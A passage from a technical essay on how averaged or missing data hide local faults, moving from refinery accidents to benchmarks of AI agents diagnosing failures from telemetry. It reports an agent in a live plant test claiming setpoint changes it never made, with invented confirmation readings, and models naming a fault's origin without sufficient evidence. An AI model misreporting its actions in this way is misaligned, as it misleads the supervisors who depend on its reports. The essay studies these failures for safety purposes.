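That assumption was false for this elbow. Steel high in nickel and copper corrodes faster in hydrofluoric acid because its protective surface film is less effective. The elbow was stamped with the steel grade the design called for, but under this stamp investigators found a fainter one for YOLOY, a brand of steel with added nickel and copper. Like a status of "healthy", the visible stamp put the elbow in the same category as its neighbours and concealed the nickel and copper content that made it corrode faster.

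Adding a hundred measuring points between 2002 and 2019 improved coverage of the circuit but gave inspectors no information about the components they still left out. How many components to inspect depends on how many bad ones there might be and how serious it would be to miss one. Choosing measurements by risk could have helped more than taking more of the same kind, since a chemical test of the steel would have identified the elbow even while its wall was still thick.

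### Whose reasoning was correct

The operator who raised the feed reasoned correctly from the available data. The unit was running normally, the change was small and routine, and no instrument in the control room showed the elbow's thickness. Of the three refinery accidents, this one most closely matches the hundred-tube reactor, except that the higher feed may have made no difference to the accident.

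The inspection programme is harder to defend, and the case against it grew stronger over time. In 1973 it was reasonable, on the available evidence, to assume that corrosion was uniform. The first documented failure of this type came in 1980. According to CSB, two engineers at Phillips Petroleum published a collection of such failures in 1993, including several in which one piece of pipe had corroded badly while the pieces next to it had hardly changed. A 2003 paper recommended a combined limit of 0.15% for nickel and copper, and the Philadelphia elbow contained 17 times that amount.

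The measurements were all consistent with the assumption because they came only from components that behaved as expected. An inspector who knew only the refinery's data could have concluded in good faith that the circuit was sound, but one who had also read the technical literature should have asked whether every component was made of the right steel.

Industry guidance did not clearly require this. The American Petroleum Institute (API), which writes many refinery standards, had warned about such steel since 1999. But the edition of its guidance in force in 2019 treated it mainly as a problem for new piping and at high temperatures, and this circuit ran at about 100 °F. CSB found that neither Philadelphia Energy Solutions nor Sunoco, the previous owner, had ever inspected all the carbon steel components in the unit. It named the lack of a requirement to do so as a contributing cause and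 concluded that a full inspection might have revealed the thin elbow and prevented the accident.

The same weakness had caused a fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, in 2012. There, too, an extremely thin pipe component ruptured, but it had been thinned by sulfidation, a form of corrosion by sulfur compounds. In *Chemical Safety Board says PES refinery explosion ‘did not have to happen’*, a report by Philadelphia's public broadcaster WHYY, Kulinowski of the CSB describes "striking similarities" between the two accidents. She adds that the failed component in Philadelphia had gone 45 years without an inspection for corrosion, although inspectors had checked other parts of the circuit as recently as 2018.

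### How accidents enter the record

EPA investigated the Tosco accident because it had serious consequences, could have been worse and offered lessons for other plants. Reports on accidents chosen for these reasons are useful, but they leave out shifts when a hot spot faded or an operator trusted an average and was right. The accidents therefore show that a hidden local fault can lead to harm, but not how often it does.

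Even Tosco's own records were incomplete. Many operators remembered numerous temperature excursions, but EPA found documents for only three before the accident, and supervisors did not always know how hot the reactors had become. Estimating the risk would require including all the unrecorded excursions, even those that ended safely.

Inspections at other plants, before or after the Philadelphia fire, are better evidence of how common hidden faults are, because they can find faults that have not caused an accident. API's 2021 edition requires refiners to check every carbon steel component in the affected parts of these units at least once. It notes that several owners had already done such inspections, and that most of these programmes found components or welds thin enough to need repair or replacement. These findings may overstate the problem if the owners who inspected first had the most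 reason to worry. But they suggest that the thin elbow in Philadelphia was far from unique, and that similar faults are often found before they cause an accident.

The reports also make it hard to say how much any one cause contributed. EPA lists eight groups of causes at Tosco, in rough order of importance. Management's failure to support safe operation is first, and the design of the temperature displays is second. The others include poor training, outdated procedures and a flawed hazard analysis. At Anacortes, a written procedure for partly filled drums might have prevented the fire without any new sensor. CSB warns that its safety bulletins, unlike its full investigations, do not review all the causes of an accident.

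Investigators know the outcome, so the decisive reading looks more obvious to them than it was at the time. At Tosco, they also could not establish exactly what the operators saw. Between its hourly records, the data logger saved a new temperature only if it had changed by more than 7 °F, and its files do not show all the swings that the operators described. The operator at the controls recalled about 690 °F at the bottom of Bed 4 and 890 °F at the top of Bed 5, but the saved peaks are 823 and 860 °F. This makes it a little uncertain whether the operators' reasoning fitted the data, though both the operator's account and the log include a temperature above the 800 °F limit.

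The people in these accidents had motives and abilities that a software agent may lack. One Tosco operator spoke of "a lot of expectation to produce barrels", and EPA thought trouble from earlier depressuring might have made the crew reluctant to try it again. An AI agent has no such memories unless someone puts them in its instructions or records, and it might follow the 800 °F rule more strictly. But the Tosco operators could send a colleague to a second set of thermocouples, and the crew at Anacortes could touch the drum. An agent can make a comparable check only if its designers give it another instrument to read or a person to ask.

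## How AI agents respond to reduced or wrong telemetry

Components of computer services can also fail while their monitoring looks normal. Engineers call this gray failure, a term Huang and colleagues introduced in 2017. According to Wu's summary of their work in *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), gray failure is behind most cloud incidents and is defined by "differential observability", meaning that the application that depends on a component has problems but the detector watching that component registers nothing.

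*Gray failures*, a guide from Amazon Web Services, shows how an average can hide a slowdown. A shared system serves three applications with mean response times of 50, 53 and 56 milliseconds. Its alarm goes off if the mean for all three, normally 53, exceeds 60. The first application's response time rises from 50 to 70 milliseconds, which may be enough to make its requests time out. The overall mean rises only to 59.7, so the alarm does not go off. If the system served a hundred applications with equal traffic, one of them could slow down by 700 milliseconds before the mean reached 60.

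In another of the guide's examples, a network fault breaks some database connections from servers in one zone (a separate group of data centres). The servers still pass their own health checks, so the program that adds capacity keeps launching servers there. This program is a very simple agent, and it responds correctly to a "healthy" status, but some of the work on the new servers will fail. AWS's *Multi-AZ observability* recommends recording errors and delays separately for each zone.

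### Errors lost between components

Wu documents 22 incidents over eight weeks in an AI assistant that one person operates. The assistant runs about 40 scheduled jobs. Some of them use language models to write news digests and similar texts, which the assistant sends to its user through messaging apps. In each incident, part of the system was failing while every automatic indicator looked normal. (Wu included only incidents of this kind.)

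In one of them, the evening digest failed two days in a row with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". The main model provider was unavailable, and daytime jobs had used up the backup provider's free quota. The backup provider reported the exhausted quota in its reply, but an adapter wrapped that reply in a generic 502 error. The next program did not read the error's body, and the last one kept only the code and its standard description. Each program handled the error reasonably, but together they removed its cause, so the final alert was enough to detect the failure but not to isolate it.

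Other errors went unreported. A summary program counted the checks that had failed but not those that had crashed, so it could report no problems even when many checks had crashed. Another 67 checks always passed for months because they ran an empty piece of code. The operator discovered this by deliberately introducing a fault that a new check should have caught.

The longest incident lasted 60 days. The operating system's privacy settings blocked both the backups to an external disk and the tools the operator used to investigate. These tools returned empty lists, which the diagnosis program recorded as normal. An empty list could mean that there was nothing to find or that the tool had no permission to look, just as a zero on the display at Tosco's refinery could mean a broken thermocouple or extreme heat.

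Language models can also hide an error by turning it into a believable story. In one case, a malformed character caused a job to fail, and a logging mistake put the resulting error messages in a model's input where news should have been. The model wrote an analysis of a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the user received it as a routine digest. Wu blames the system for supplying polluted input and says that the model behaved as trained. But a careful reader would have recognized the error messages, so this was at least partly a failure of reasoning.

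The user found about 70% of the problems by reading the assistant's output, while more than 4,000 automatic tests found almost none. This comparison somewhat understates the tests' value, because problems they caught early never became silent incidents. In a follow-up paper, *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, Wu (2026) built a program to do this reading. Of 24 past incidents, 16 had left no trace in the text that users saw, so no reader of that text could have detected them. The program caught all six known patterns in its test set but none of the four new ones.

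These records come from a single system. Its operator and the AI model that helped build it classified the incidents themselves, and the same model drafted both papers. The percentages may therefore not apply to other systems, but the detailed accounts of how each error disappeared are still useful.

### The same run at six levels of detail

*TelemetrySuffBench*, published in August 2026, asks language models to diagnose the same failed run several times and changes only how much of the run's record they see.

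Each run is a simulated job in which a chain of software components has to update one ticket, document or order. In a faulty run, one component selects a valid reference to the wrong record, such as an outdated version, but this causes no visible problem at first. Some steps later, another program looks up the reference, a tool successfully updates the wrong record, and a final check finds the mismatch. The model has to decide whether the run contains a fault and, if so, identify the step that introduced it.

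The test has 312 such records, or traces, of which 96 are clean and 216 contain a fault. The faulty traces form 108 pairs. Both runs in a pair have the same task and symptom, but the fault comes from a different component in each.

Five models diagnosed six versions of every run. The table gives the range of their scores. F1 combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of faults that raised an alarm, and 100% is a perfect score.

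| Version of the trace | What it keeps | Detection (F1) | Correct origin step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | everything except the answer | 99.3–100% | 33.8–97.2% |
| Metadata | event types, statuses, links between events, tool names and arguments | 99.5–100% | at most 0.5% |
| OpenTelemetry-compatible and OpenInference-compatible | fields with a direct equivalent in two telemetry standards | 99.5–100% | at most 0.5% |
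| Content-redacted | all events and links, with inputs, outputs and other content blanked out | 78.9–100% | at most 0.5% |
| Structural | order, types and statuses of events, and links between them | 82.7–100% | 0% |

With the full trace, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 found the origin of the failure in 97.2% of faulty runs, and Qwen 3.7 Max found it in 33.8%. With the metadata or either standard format, all five models still detected nearly every failure but almost never found its origin. In about 98% of these cases, they chose the step that updated the wrong record. The damage became visible at that step, but the tool was correctly following an instruction from an earlier component.

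Detection was easy in this test because each faulty run ended with a failed check, and most versions showed that result. In the hundred-tube reactor, no failed check appears before the agent raises the feed. The two standard formats kept the same fields here, so they count as one test of generic telemetry, not as separate tests of two standards.

A second experiment removed one kind of information at a time. When the telemetry omitted which reference each component had selected, every model's accuracy fell to zero. Without that information, the two runs in each pair look identical, so no method of diagnosis could be right about more than half of the runs. The models scored below half because 98% of their answers named the step that looked up the reference.

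Without the table that maps each reference to its record, accuracy was between 9% and 66%. But when the trace left out the tools' inputs and the changes the tools made, four of the five models did at least as well as with the full trace. The omitted details described the fault's consequences and may have distracted the models from its origin. An agent therefore needs particular facts, which a longer record may not contain.

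The result also held for 218 recordings of real agents that had failed without anyone planting a fault. The models never found the decisive step when the content was blanked out, and they found it in only 9.6% to 24.3% of the full recordings.

### Identical records with different causes

*TelemetrySuffBench* also contains an exact case of state aliasing. For 72 pairs of faulty runs whose faults began in different places, it removed enough information to make the model's input identical, character for character, within each pair. The only justified answer is that the evidence is insufficient, and the models were instructed to abstain in such cases.

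The test did this in two ways. A sparse version removed as much information as possible, while a rich version kept as much as possible without revealing which run was which. In the sparse version, no model gave a valid answer that named a single origin. The table shows the results for the rich version, first with the basic instructions and then with an added instruction to rule out alternative explanations before answering. The last column shows how often models abstained needlessly on other detailed traces that did reveal the origin.

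| Model | Named one origin without sufficient evidence | Same, when told to rule out alternatives | Needless abstention, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | 0% | 0%, 0.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.4% | 13.9% | 24.3%, 34.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 38.9% | 3.5%, 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 100% | 0%, 0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 100% | 100% | 0%, 0% |

Most models answered far more often when given the rich traces, although these were no more informative about the origin than the sparse ones. The models seem to have judged the evidence partly by its quantity. If this carries over to a plant, an agent that receives only the mean tube temperature may recognize how little it knows, while one that receives fifty flows, pressures and hourly averages may be more confident even though it has no reading from any single tube.

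Telling the models to rule out alternatives helped three of them. GPT-5.5 correctly named an origin or correctly abstained in 86.1% of cases, up from 74.1% without the instruction. GPT-5.6 Sol improved only from 74.7% to 75.7%, because it also abstained more often when it could have answered. In a fresh set of runs, the instruction also reduced unsupported answers from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but not from Qwen 3.7 Max. Designers would therefore need to test such an instruction on their own model and data.

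### Explicit errors and plausible wrong values

An agent may also receive data that are complete but false. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested how often agents notice. Six models worked through 24 tasks in simulated environments such as a file system, a travel-booking service and a vehicle's controls. In most trials, the software that ran their tools introduced one fault partway through.

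Three of the four kinds of fault produced an explicit error message: the tool timed out, was no longer available, or rejected a parameter because its name had supposedly changed. In the fourth, the tool gave no warning and returned a plausible but wrong result, such as a number off by 20% to 60% or a list missing one item.

Kraishan ran 1,920 trials. In 226, the agent never made a call that would have triggered the fault, which left 1,694 for analysis. A language model classified each agent's next message by whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

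| What the tool returned | Trials | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 379 | 91.6% |
| Tool unavailable | 273 | 91.2% |
| Parameter rejected | 284 | 91.2% |
| Plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% |
| Correct result | 306 | 26.8% |

Across the three kinds of explicit error, the rate was 91.3%. Agents also reported problems in 26.8% of trials in which the tool had worked (last row), so some of the 58.8% may be false alarms that happened to coincide with a real fault. If agents raised false alarms at the same rate when the values were wrong, they noticed about 44% of the wrong values (0.268 + 0.732 × 0.44 ≈ 0.59).

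These figures are based on what the agents wrote, so an agent that noticed a problem but did not mention it counts as having missed it. The judging model agreed with a human on 86% of the trials that both assessed, which is enough to support a gap of more than 30 points.

Kraishan compared three models that reason at length before acting with ordinary versions from the same families. The reasoning models noticed faults less often, by 9.3 percentage points on average. They were 10.4 points more likely to change their next action, but they recovered from the faults about equally often. The difference in noticing was clear only for the Qwen models (16.6 points), and it was smaller and less certain for Claude and DeepSeek. Three pairs of models, none among the strongest of 2026, are too few to support a general rule about reasoning.

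Kraishan also told two Claude models to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was what they expected. The models noticed 59.6% of wrong values with this instruction and 60.6% without it. In an earlier experiment that Kraishan cites, a short warning worked better, but the models only had to judge a single result. It may be harder to follow a general instruction to check while also carrying out a plan.

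The wrong values had little effect on the final state of the simulated environments. Agents that received a wrong value left the environment in the same final state as a fault-free run in 60.4% of trials, close to the 63.3% rate at which two fault-free runs matched each other. Kraishan explains that an agent often just read the wrong value and repeated it to the user. This is less reassuring for a plant, where an agent reads temperatures to decide what to do with the feed.

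### How much of this applies to averages

Neither *TelemetrySuffBench* nor Kraishan's experiment tests averages of physical sensor readings. *TelemetrySuffBench* uses records of agents' own work. Kraishan's quiet faults are false values, whereas a mean of 80.3 °C is correct.

A false value can contradict other things the agent knows. For example, an agent might notice that a car's fuel level exceeds the size of its tank, or that an item has disappeared from a list it saw a moment ago. An accurate mean gives the agent no such contradiction to notice, so an instruction to check the mean against expectations would be unlikely to help even if the agent followed it perfectly. The 58.8% figure therefore doesn't measure how often agents would question an accurate mean, but it does suggest that they shouldn't be relied on to question data that arrive in the expected format.

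The identical traces in *TelemetrySuffBench* are closer to the reactor case, because both involve state aliasing. However, the models were diagnosing runs that had already failed, and their instructions offered "insufficient evidence" as an answer. An agent told to increase output sees no failure yet, and may not have been told that it can decline. It also has to choose an action, and the right action may be clear even if the diagnosis is uncertain.

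Better telemetry would not prevent every failure. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the most common fault, at 42%, was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information.

### Tests on building equipment

Lee, Vidyaratne and colleagues (2025) ran the published experiment that comes closest to comparing summaries with individual readings, in *Exploring LLM-based Frameworks for Fault Diagnosis*. They simulated ten days of hourly data from nine sensors in a building's cooling system, with refrigerant leaks, compressor faults and blocked filters. They gave a small language model, GPT-4.1-nano, either the raw readings or summary statistics and asked whether the latest hour was abnormal. The model reached an F1 score of 84% with the statistics and 79% to 81% with the raw readings.

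The other scores suggest that the model scored higher with the statistics because it called nearly every hour abnormal, not because summaries helped it detect faults. With the statistics, it caught 99% of the abnormal hours, but only 73% of its alarms were right and 73% of its answers were correct overall. A program that called every hour abnormal would score almost exactly the same, because about 73% of the hours were abnormal. The simple rule-based detector that Lee and colleagues used for comparison seems to have called every hour abnormal. The raw readings mainly made the model raise fewer alarms, which lowered its score on data with so many faults.

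The statistics also differed from the reactor's mean. Lee and colleagues computed them separately for each sensor over time and included the minimum and maximum, so an extreme reading remained visible. The model only had to recognize faults, not act on them.

In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let agents act on a real plant that supplies very dry air to a test chamber. In 14 live runs, agents had to raise either the humidity or the temperature slightly by changing a setpoint, and they reached the target range in 12. A separate safety program checked all 61 of their commands and refused 25, mostly because the agent had chosen a setpoint it was not allowed to change.

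The plant's operators had already learned that a status of "normal" could hide an abnormal cycle in the unit that dries the air. Joo and Kim replayed four past incidents to test whether agents use such lessons. In two of them, moving the relevant lesson from the agents' instructions to a searchable journal lowered their diagnosis scores from 0.89 to 0.64 and from 1.02 to 0.86. A score of 1 is roughly a perfect answer. Agents could search the journal throughout, but did so in only 4 of 24 trials. They might similarly ignore individual tube temperatures that they have to request, although Joo and Kim did not vary how much the sensor data were aggregated.

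The agents' own reports were also unreliable. In at least 4 of the 14 live runs, they reported setpoint changes they had not made. One agent issued no commands for more than three hours while reporting five changes, four of them with invented confirmation readings. When it saw that the setpoint had not moved, it blamed the plant. A supervisor who relied on the agent's reports would have been misled about the state of the plant, even though the plant's sensors were working.

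More accurate observations do not always improve an agent's performance. In *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), an agent working on a mechanical puzzle of interlocking joints did worse when it had more accurate information about the joints' positions. The paper considers whether misreading the positions helped by adding randomness to the agent's attempts. That could be useful in a puzzle, where a wrong move does little harm, but a reactor does not allow the same kind of trial and error.

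### The missing direct test

A direct test would put an agent in charge of a plant with one weak component and ask it to increase output. The agent would receive only an average in some runs and the individual readings in others. The test would compare how often the agent damaged the component and how often it refused a safe increase. A limited search in December 2026 found no published experiment of this kind and no documented incident in which a deployed AI agent caused harm because an average had hidden a local fault.

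In related work, Vyas and colleagues warn that an agent that cannot tell which component has failed may repeatedly propose plausible actions that do not apply. Wu describes an assistant that made a reasonable choice that silenced it for 13 hours. It saved a note about a finished task in an ordinary-looking file. The software running the assistant treated text in that file as a signal to answer with a short code if nothing needed attention, and another program removed the code from outgoing messages, so the user received no replies. The assistant would have chosen differently if it had known the file's purpose, but the incident did not involve averaged data.

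The absence of documented incidents is weak evidence that agents are safe with summary data. Harm from an agent acting on such data might look like an ordinary equipment failure, and investigators could recognize it only if they knew what data the agent had received. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, compares AI agents that respond to faults in computer services with automatic control systems, and predicts that these agents will cause incidents.

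Hochstein was responding to software engineer Boris Tane's proposal that agents handle alerts first and call a human only when they cannot solve the problem. This requires agents to detect when their evidence is insufficient. On the detailed but ambiguous traces in *TelemetrySuffBench*, Claude Opus 5 usually did so, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max never did, so some models might never call a human.

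## Telling missing evidence from faulty reasoning

After an accident, an agent's record shows a harmful action and the reasons the agent gave for it. Investigators usually can't tell from the record whether the agent reasoned badly from good data or reasoned well from data that didn't show the fault. They can learn more by rerunning the decision and changing only what the agent sees.

### Replaying the decision

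Suppose investigators have saved everything the reactor's agent received before it raised the feed. They can replay the decision in three ways:

1. They give the agent exactly what it had, including the mean of 80.3 °C. They repeat this many times, because a language model can answer differently from run to run.
2. They add the temperature of every tube and of the coolant.
3. They keep those readings and point out the decisive fact, which is that one tube is 60 degrees hotter than the coolant while the others are 30 degrees hotter.

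The fact must already be in the readings. If the investigators also mentioned, say, a blockage that a technician found later, they would be adding new evidence and could no longer tell from the result whether the agent had overlooked something.

| Same data | Tube readings added | Fact pointed out | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the feed | Holds it | Holds it | The agent lacked evidence that it would have used |
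| Raises the feed | Raises it | Holds it | The agent lacked the evidence, and would have overlooked it anyway |
| Raises the feed | Raises it | Raises it | The agent doesn't know what the fact implies, or has no reason to protect the tube |
| Raises it in some runs only | Holds it | Holds it | The original decision was partly chance |

An agent might hold the feed merely because any long list of temperatures makes it cautious. Investigators should therefore also give it a hundred healthy readings and check that it still raises the feed.

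To prove that the agent reasoned correctly from the mean, investigators need more than the pattern in the top row. They must also establish state aliasing by finding a safe plant that would have produced exactly the same data, such as one with every tube at 80.3 °C. The agent may still have been wrong to act without asking for more data, but that is a different mistake from misreading the data it had.

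### Absent, unrequested and unused evidence

Some evidence doesn't exist because nobody took the measurement, as with the elbow that burst in Philadelphia. Other evidence exists but nobody asks for it, as was usually the case with the temperatures on the panel under Tosco's reactor. An agent can also receive evidence and not use it, as Tosco's operators did when a reading of 823 °F appeared in the control room.

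New sensors help only when the evidence is absent. If the evidence was available but the agent didn't request it, the remedy is a better search or a better default display. If the agent had the evidence but didn't use it, the remedy is better reasoning or more knowledge of the plant.

"The same data" is also ambiguous if the reactor's agent could have asked for tube temperatures but never did. Investigators should then run one replay with only the readings it received and another with the same access it had. The agent's inference from the mean may be valid even though it investigated poorly.

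Cloud services are good for studying this because engineers can record an incident's telemetry and let many agents investigate it. These services often consist of dozens of small programs that call one another, so a fault in one causes errors in others. The agent's task is to name the component where the fault started.

### Evidence that agents never requested

In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave 500 incidents in a train-booking system to ten combinations of agent program and language model, producing 5,000 investigations. They mapped how each fault had spread from service to service so they could check whether an agent had looked where the evidence was.

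The researchers studied the failures of one program, ThinkDepth.ai, most closely. It named the right service in 79.2% of incidents with the model Qwen 3.5 Plus and in 90.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two of them classified all 154 failures by hand. The table shows some of the defects they found. A single run could have several.

| Defect | Qwen (104 failures) | Sonnet (50 failures) |
|---|---|---|
| *Not requested* | | |
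| No check of a named component's resources or restarts | 63.5% | 34% |
| No comparison with a healthy period | 51.9% | 26% |
| No look below the service level for the failing unit | 16.3% | 18% |
| *Received but misread or discounted* | | |
| Confused which side of a call the data described | 61.5% | 86% |
| Took silence or missing data for health | 44.2% | 30% |
| Took the loudest symptom for the cause | 32.7% | 42% |
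| Kept an early hypothesis despite contrary evidence | 34.6% | 28% |

In about one in six failed runs, the agent did not look below the service level, which is the defect closest to relying on a plant-wide mean. Failed runs still made plenty of queries. In one agent program, they took 11 more rounds on average than successful runs.

A defect in a failed run did not necessarily cause the failure, because successful runs have defects too. On a second benchmark, Lu and colleagues counted an average of 3.29 kinds of defect in failed runs and 0.71 in successful ones. They got better evidence of cause by testing a remedy, which gave agents a profile of the available data before the first query and prompts to check their own investigation. Accuracy rose in all 14 configurations, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points. The share of runs in which agents abandoned a data source after an error or an empty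 result fell from 15.1% to 4.7%, but agents confused the two sides of a call about as often as before. The remedy seems to have improved how agents searched for evidence more than how they interpreted it.

An agent may also fail to request evidence because its designers fixed the steps of the investigation in advance. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared five published agents of this kind with three simple harnesses on 90 incidents from eight public datasets. In the first harness, the model writes its own database queries. In the second, OpenAI's Codex, it writes and runs its own analysis code. In the third, it receives a package of selected evidence in a single call. On average across up to three mid-tier models, the simple harnesses ranked the true culprit first in 65% to 77% of incidents, compared with 16% to 53% for the published agents.

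One incident shows how fixed steps can miss the evidence. In an online shop, a configuration fault cut off the inventory service, so the shopping cart's calls to it failed. The inventory service reported no errors, but its requests fell from about 1,450 a minute to none. In the cart service, log lines about refused connections rose from 43 to 609.

All three simple harnesses identified inventory as the cause. FoA, a published agent, chose a generic procedure with no step for reading logs and identified the cart as the cause. Another published agent, mABC, followed the chain of calls from the alert but examined only the calls each service received, so it could not detect a service that had stopped receiving them. Two statistical methods scored only increases and ranked the collapse in inventory's requests 372nd of 373 measurements.

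Every agent in this case used the same model and had the same telemetry behind it, so the successful runs show that the evidence existed and that the model could use it when given better access. The general conclusion is less certain. FoA was designed for alerts that state the type of fault, but Bi and colleagues withheld the fault type because it would give away the answer. They also acknowledge that they have not shown that fixed steps cause the lower accuracy, which would require removing the fixed steps from one agent and changing nothing else.

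### Evidence that agents received but did not use

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cloud-OpsBench*, recorded 754 incidents so that every agent making the same query gets the same response. They kept an incident only if an agent could retrieve all the facts that their diagnosis required, which rules out absent evidence. They then compared the final diagnosis with the facts that each agent had actually collected. These are the results for two of their eleven models on a demonstration shop, partly calculated from the published totals:

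| | GPT-5 | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, complete evidence | 35% | 33% |
| Right diagnosis, incomplete evidence | 33% | 9% |
| Wrong diagnosis, incomplete evidence | 28% | 36% |
| Wrong diagnosis, complete evidence | 4% | 22% |

When GPT-5 misdiagnosed an incident, it usually had not collected all the evidence it needed. Qwen3-14B had all the evidence in more than a third of its wrong diagnoses. The two models therefore need different fixes, even though they used the same tools on the same incidents.

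An agent's outcome alone doesn't prove whether its reasoning was sound. About half of GPT-5's correct diagnoses rested on incomplete evidence. The researchers audited 100 such runs from three models. In 73, the agent had stopped at a revealing error message without checking what caused it, and in 22 it had guessed from ambiguous observations. The other five had found a valid route that the benchmark did not recognise. In one case, an agent saw that a program could not connect to its database and correctly blamed a wrong port number, but never looked up which port the database used.

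Agents sometimes created misleading evidence themselves. Some tested a connection on the wrong port and treated the resulting failure as a symptom of the incident. Investigators who replay only the data such an agent received would repeat its mistake without noticing.

Collecting more evidence improved diagnosis only modestly. *Cloud-OpsBench* compared a basic agent loop with Codex, using the model GLM-5.1 on the train-booking service. The share of runs with complete evidence rose from 38% with the basic loop to 81% with Codex, but the share with a correct diagnosis rose only from 55% to 67%.

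Bi and colleagues found the same gap by comparing models. When they replaced the small model GPT-6 Luna with the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol, accuracy rose by 14 to 18 points, but the agents queried the component at fault in only two to five more incidents per hundred. Most of the improvement must have come from how the stronger model used the evidence. More reasoning effort made agents query more components but raised accuracy by only two to four points.

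Researchers can also study reasoning by fixing the evidence in advance. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) turned telemetry into short alerts before any model saw it, then ran 48,000 diagnoses with six open models. The best model had the right component and fault type among its top three answers in at most 36% of runs on one dataset and 9% on the other. The researchers then used GPT-5 to check 3,073 of the runs for 16 kinds of reasoning failure. Correct answers were at least 45% less likely in runs where the model settled on one idea too early, repeated itself without progress, selected evidence arbitrarily or ignored later contrary evidence. This is only an association, because hard incidents could cause both the failures and the wrong answers. The models were also much weaker than those of late 2026, and the alerts may have left out something important.

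### Evidence that an agent cannot interpret

An agent can also have the right readings and reason carefully, but not know what the readings mean. Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, separated this problem from missing evidence. Each incident in their benchmark, OpenRCA, comes with half an hour of telemetry, about 2 gigabytes. They reduced the metrics once to a list of readings that had crossed a threshold, then gave every version of their agent that same list and the same tools for searching logs and traces.

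Gopal and Krishnan first audited the agent's failures with a second agent that knew the right answer and tried to build a chain of evidence leading to it. They classed a failure as a gap in reasoning if the second agent succeeded, and as ambiguous data if it didn't. This resembles the replay in which investigators point out the decisive fact, but it doesn't test whether the original agent would have changed its answer. An agent that knows the answer can also build a chain to it when the evidence alone wouldn't establish it. Gopal and Krishnan accept that the audit therefore overcounts reasoning failures.

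They avoided that problem in their next step by turning the audits into general rules for recognising faults and giving these to the agent on a second installation, which had contributed nothing to the rules. With the same evidence, the agent got 28 of 78 cases fully correct with the rules, compared with 11 without them. The rules corrected 19 cases, but two that had been fully correct no longer were. Unless some of the 19 were lucky guesses, the agent already had enough evidence to solve them. With rules written without any incident data, it solved 15 cases, so most of the gain appears to come from the content of the rules drawn from the audits.

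Investigators of the reactor could add a similar replay that gives the agent general knowledge but no new facts about the incident. For example, they might explain that a tube with half the cooling warms twice as much when the feed goes up. If the agent then holds the feed, it already had the readings it needed and lacked only the rule for interpreting them.

### Condensed evidence or raw access

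These studies reach different conclusions about how much telemetry a model should see. *EviRCA* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest result in favour of condensing it. Its program searches the telemetry for anomalies and writes a card for each, listing the component, resource type, onset time and supporting measurements. The model reasons from these cards and can request a particular series or a sample of logs, but it cannot run its own code on the raw data.

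This system was fully correct on 43.9% of OpenRCA's 335 incidents with one model and 40.6% with another. The benchmark's own agent, RCA-Agent, writes code to analyse the raw telemetry. With the same models, it was fully correct on about 13% and used 15 to 26 times as much text. *EviRCA* argues that language models handle large volumes of numbers badly and sometimes invent data points, while ordinary programs detect anomalies reliably.

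Combining readings sometimes revealed a fault that no single reading showed. In a telecom system, a failing server's own measurements often looked normal, and the fault showed only as slowness in the programs running on it. The diagnostic system combined these signs of slowness into one card for the server. Without that step, accuracy on the telecom incidents fell by 37 points.

Removing some kinds of data can also help. In Riddell and colleagues' experiments, models often did better without the numerous, noisy alerts about calls between services, but they did worse without alerts about metrics or logs.

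The main objection is that a model cannot use evidence that the selection has dropped. The true component was missing from the evidence in 22.5% of *EviRCA*'s failures on single-fault incidents. For network faults in one of the three systems, the figure was 89.6%. Better reasoning over the cards alone would not have fixed the failures where the component was missing.

Bi and colleagues also found an advantage for raw access. The harness that received one package of selected evidence was right in 65.3% of incidents, compared with 72.8% for the one that wrote database queries and 77.2% for Codex. With GPT-6 Luna, the package harness failed all three attempts on 26% of incidents, while the other two did so on 14% to 16%. Repeated failure on the same data would be expected if the package lacked the evidence, but a model that answers in one call also cannot check its first idea.

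The two sides' results are less directly comparable than they appear. RCA-Agent, the raw-access agent that *EviRCA* outperformed, itself relies partly on summaries. As Bi and colleagues point out, its controlling model never receives the data, only summaries from a second component that runs the code. RCA-Agent also performed worse than all three of their simple harnesses. They left *EviRCA* out of their comparison because it needs a hand-written description of each system, so the best condensed-data system and the best raw-access agents have not been tested on the same incidents.

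Gopal and Krishnan's figures suggest that condensing alone may matter little. Using GPT-5.2, they compared the benchmark's agent with their own condensed version without added rules. The condensed version scored higher on two systems (17.1% against 11.4%, and 35.3% against 29.4%), lower on a third (14.1% against 16.7%), and the same on the fourth (27.9%). The agents differed in other ways too, but these gaps were all much smaller than the effect of the rules.

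None of these results supports giving an agent only a plant-wide mean. The successful condensed systems select unusual readings and label each with its component. For the reactor, a card showing that one tube has been at 110 °C since Tuesday would be shorter than a hundred temperatures and probably more useful. Cards can miss a fault that the detector does not recognise, such as the collapse in inventory's requests.

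An agent can have both a summary and access to the raw data. Lu and colleagues gave their agents a profile describing what data exist, and the agents could still query all of it. In five repeated runs on 400 incidents, adding only this profile raised average accuracy from 43.5% to 48.0%.

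## When an observation is sufficient for an action

An agent that receives only the reactor's mean temperature can still take some actions safely. Under a strict criterion, the agent takes an action only if it is safe in every plant state that fits its observations. Many states fit a mean of 80.3 °C, but two are enough to illustrate the criterion.

| Action | All tubes at 80.3 °C | One tube at 110 °C, the rest at 80 °C | Safe in both? |
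|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the feed | safe | safe | yes |
| Hold the feed | safe | safe | yes |
| Raise the feed enough to warm healthy tubes by 10 °C | safe | the weak tube reaches 130 °C | no |

This state aliasing matters only for the increase, because the other two actions are safe either way.

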